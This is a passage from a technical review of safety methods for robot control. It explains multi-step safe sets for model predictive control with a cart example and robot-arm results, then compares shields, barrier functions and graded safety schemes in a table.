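The methods so far require an invariant set, even if they describe it only through a backup policy. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for *model predictive control*, which plans $N$ steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Designers usually require each plan to end in an invariant set so that a next plan always exists. But a learned approximation of such a set may lie inside the maximal safe set and still not be invariant.

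For example, suppose the cart moves towards a wall at up to 4 m/s, chooses an action ten times a second and can reduce its speed by 0.2 m/s per step. A program has learned the correct safe set, $p \ge v^2/4$, except that it wrongly leaves out all speeds between 1.95 and 2.05 m/s. A cart at 2.2 m/s with just enough room to stop has to brake fully, so its next speed is 2.0 m/s, which is in the gap. The learned set is therefore not invariant. But one step later the cart is at 1.8 m/s and back in the set, and it was never in danger of hitting the wall.

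Lunardi and colleagues define several kinds of set that allow such gaps. Let $\mathcal{B}_j(S)$ be all states from which the machine can reach the set $S$ in exactly $j$ steps without breaking any hard constraint on the way, including obstacles and joint limits. An invariant set satisfies $S \subseteq \mathcal{B}_1(S)$. The other definitions allow the machine more steps to return to $S$.

To see how far learned sets were from meeting each definition, they tested 100,000 states near the boundary of each of two sets for a robot arm, with $N = 45$. The last two columns give the share of states for which the program found no suitable plan.

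| Kind of set | Condition | Four-joint set | Five-joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control invariant | $S \subseteq \mathcal{B}_1(S)$ | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Up-to-$N$-step | $S \subseteq \mathcal{B}_K(S)$ for one $K \le N$ | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Within-$N$-step | $S \subseteq \bigcup_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{B}_j(S)$ | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Back-and-forth-$N$-step | $\mathcal{B}_k(S) \subseteq \mathcal{B}_N(S)$ for one $k < N$ | 0.031% | 0.079% |
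| Back-and-forth-within-$N$-step | $\mathcal{B}_r(S) \subseteq \bigcup_{j=r+1}^{N}\mathcal{B}_j(S)$ for one $r < N$ | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The second definition requires the same number of steps from every state, while the third lets it vary. The cart's learned set meets the third with $N = 2$. It meets the second only with $K = 11$ or more, because for any smaller $K$ some starting speed puts the cart in the gap after exactly $K$ steps of full braking.

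The last two definitions are easier to satisfy because they let the controller rely on the plan it already has. If that plan reaches $S$ in ten steps, the controller can follow it while looking for a new one, and the number of remaining steps counts down from ten. The last definition requires only that, for some $r$ in the countdown, every state that can reach $S$ in $r$ steps can also reach it in some larger number of steps up to $N$. At that point the controller has a new plan, and the countdown restarts from a higher number.

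Lunardi and colleagues prove that three planning methods keep the machine within its hard constraints if the set meets the definition each method requires. The *receding-constraint* method needs an up-to-$N$-step set. The *parallel-constraint* method needs only the last kind in the table, but it solves up to $N$ planning problems at once. A conventional planner that must end each plan in $S$ can use a back-and-forth-$N$-step set, but it may have to follow an old plan for up to $N$ steps without corrections.

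None of the tested sets fully met any definition, so these theorems do not strictly apply to the arm. As a backup, the controllers can abort the task. If the program finds no new plan, the arm follows the old one into $S$ and then stops. This works even if $S$ meets none of the definitions, as long as the arm can stop safely from every state in $S$ and the program can compute the stop in time.

In 400 simulated runs per method, an arm with four moving joints had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. With a horizon of 15 steps, a planner without a safe set failed in almost 70% of runs. A planner that had to end every plan at a standstill never failed, but its cost was more than 30% above the optimum. With a horizon of 45 steps and a safety margin above 30%, the receding-constraint method failed in fewer than 2% of runs, at a cost roughly 15–18% above the optimum. Both new methods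 also failed less often than the planner without a safe set when the model's masses were wrong.

A real six-joint arm controlled by the receding-constraint method followed a box in a person's hand without violating any constraints. Because the joints had high friction, Lunardi and colleagues planned from the predicted state instead of the measured one, so the experiment did not test how the planner reacts when something pushes the arm off its path.

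Like safety levels, these sets involve two boundaries. The machine should return to the learned set and must never violate the hard constraints, which form the outer limit. Allowing the machine to leave the learned set temporarily makes that set easier to find. But each exit is part of a plan that already includes the return. If an unexpected push leaves the machine in a state with no such plan, the multi-step definitions no longer help.

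### The approaches side by side

The table compares the main approaches. "Breach" means the machine is outside the set the method tries to keep it in. The thresholds are numbers or boundaries a designer has to justify.

| Approach | Guarantee inside the set | After a breach | Permissiveness | Modelling effort | Thresholds | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield on a grid | Holds if the model covers all real behaviour | No action specified | High on a fine grid | High | One failure boundary | Automatic for small models |
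| Control barrier function | Holds if the function is valid and the model correct | Pull back to the set, no outer limit | Depends on set and gain | High | One boundary, one gain | Hard for complex machines |
| Predictive shield, PS2-RL | Holds if the simulation is accurate | No guarantee | Grows with the quality of the backup | Simulator and small base set | One boundary, one horizon | Only the base set needs a proof |
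| Multi-step sets | Hard constraints hold if the set meets its definition | Return within $N$ steps if planned | High | Model and learned set | One boundary, one horizon, one margin | Sampling only, so far |
| Siemens classes | Holds if the safety function is exact | None from supercritical states | Depends on the backup | Low to moderate, needs runs | One reward threshold | Hard, because the function is learned |
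| Graceful control | Both boundaries hold with unlimited actuation | Return before the failsafe boundary, same condition | Lower, with a speed cap at any distance | As for a barrier function | Two boundaries, one gain | Short proof, separate check of actuator limits |
| Response table (LEANSAFEHRC) | Correct response for the level, no collision guarantee | Stricter response | Often low | Very low | Four | Easy for the code, not for the thresholds |
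| Blended policies (AutoSafe) | Holds if the linear model is good enough | Safe controller, no guarantee | High away from the boundary | Moderate | One takeover threshold | Standard calculation for the linear model |
| Ranked requirements (PoSafeNet) | Top requirement holds under strict conditions | Lower requirements give way first | High, always produces an action | One barrier function per requirement | One boundary each, plus the order | Hard if requirements conflict |
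| Several thresholds on a learned critic | A stated probability at best | Depends on the response | Adjustable | Low, needs labelled runs | One per level | A separate test for each level |

Several of these comparisons are inferred from how the methods work, because nobody appears to have tested them directly. The closest experiments are AutoSafe's comparison with a hard switch, Chen and Nan's tests of their guardrail with one level removed, and the wall simulations of Moon and colleagues.

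No published experiment seems to compare a graded scheme with a binary filter whose safe set is close to maximal, such as PS2-RL with a long backup horizon. Yun and colleagues tested only against penalties and other single-set methods, and Lunardi and colleagues only against other planners. A useful test would use the same model and actuator limits for both approaches, push the machine out of its safe set, and measure the damage as well as the number of violations. Counting violations alone can't show the benefit of a failsafe level, because a scratched bumper and a fatal crash each count as one violation.
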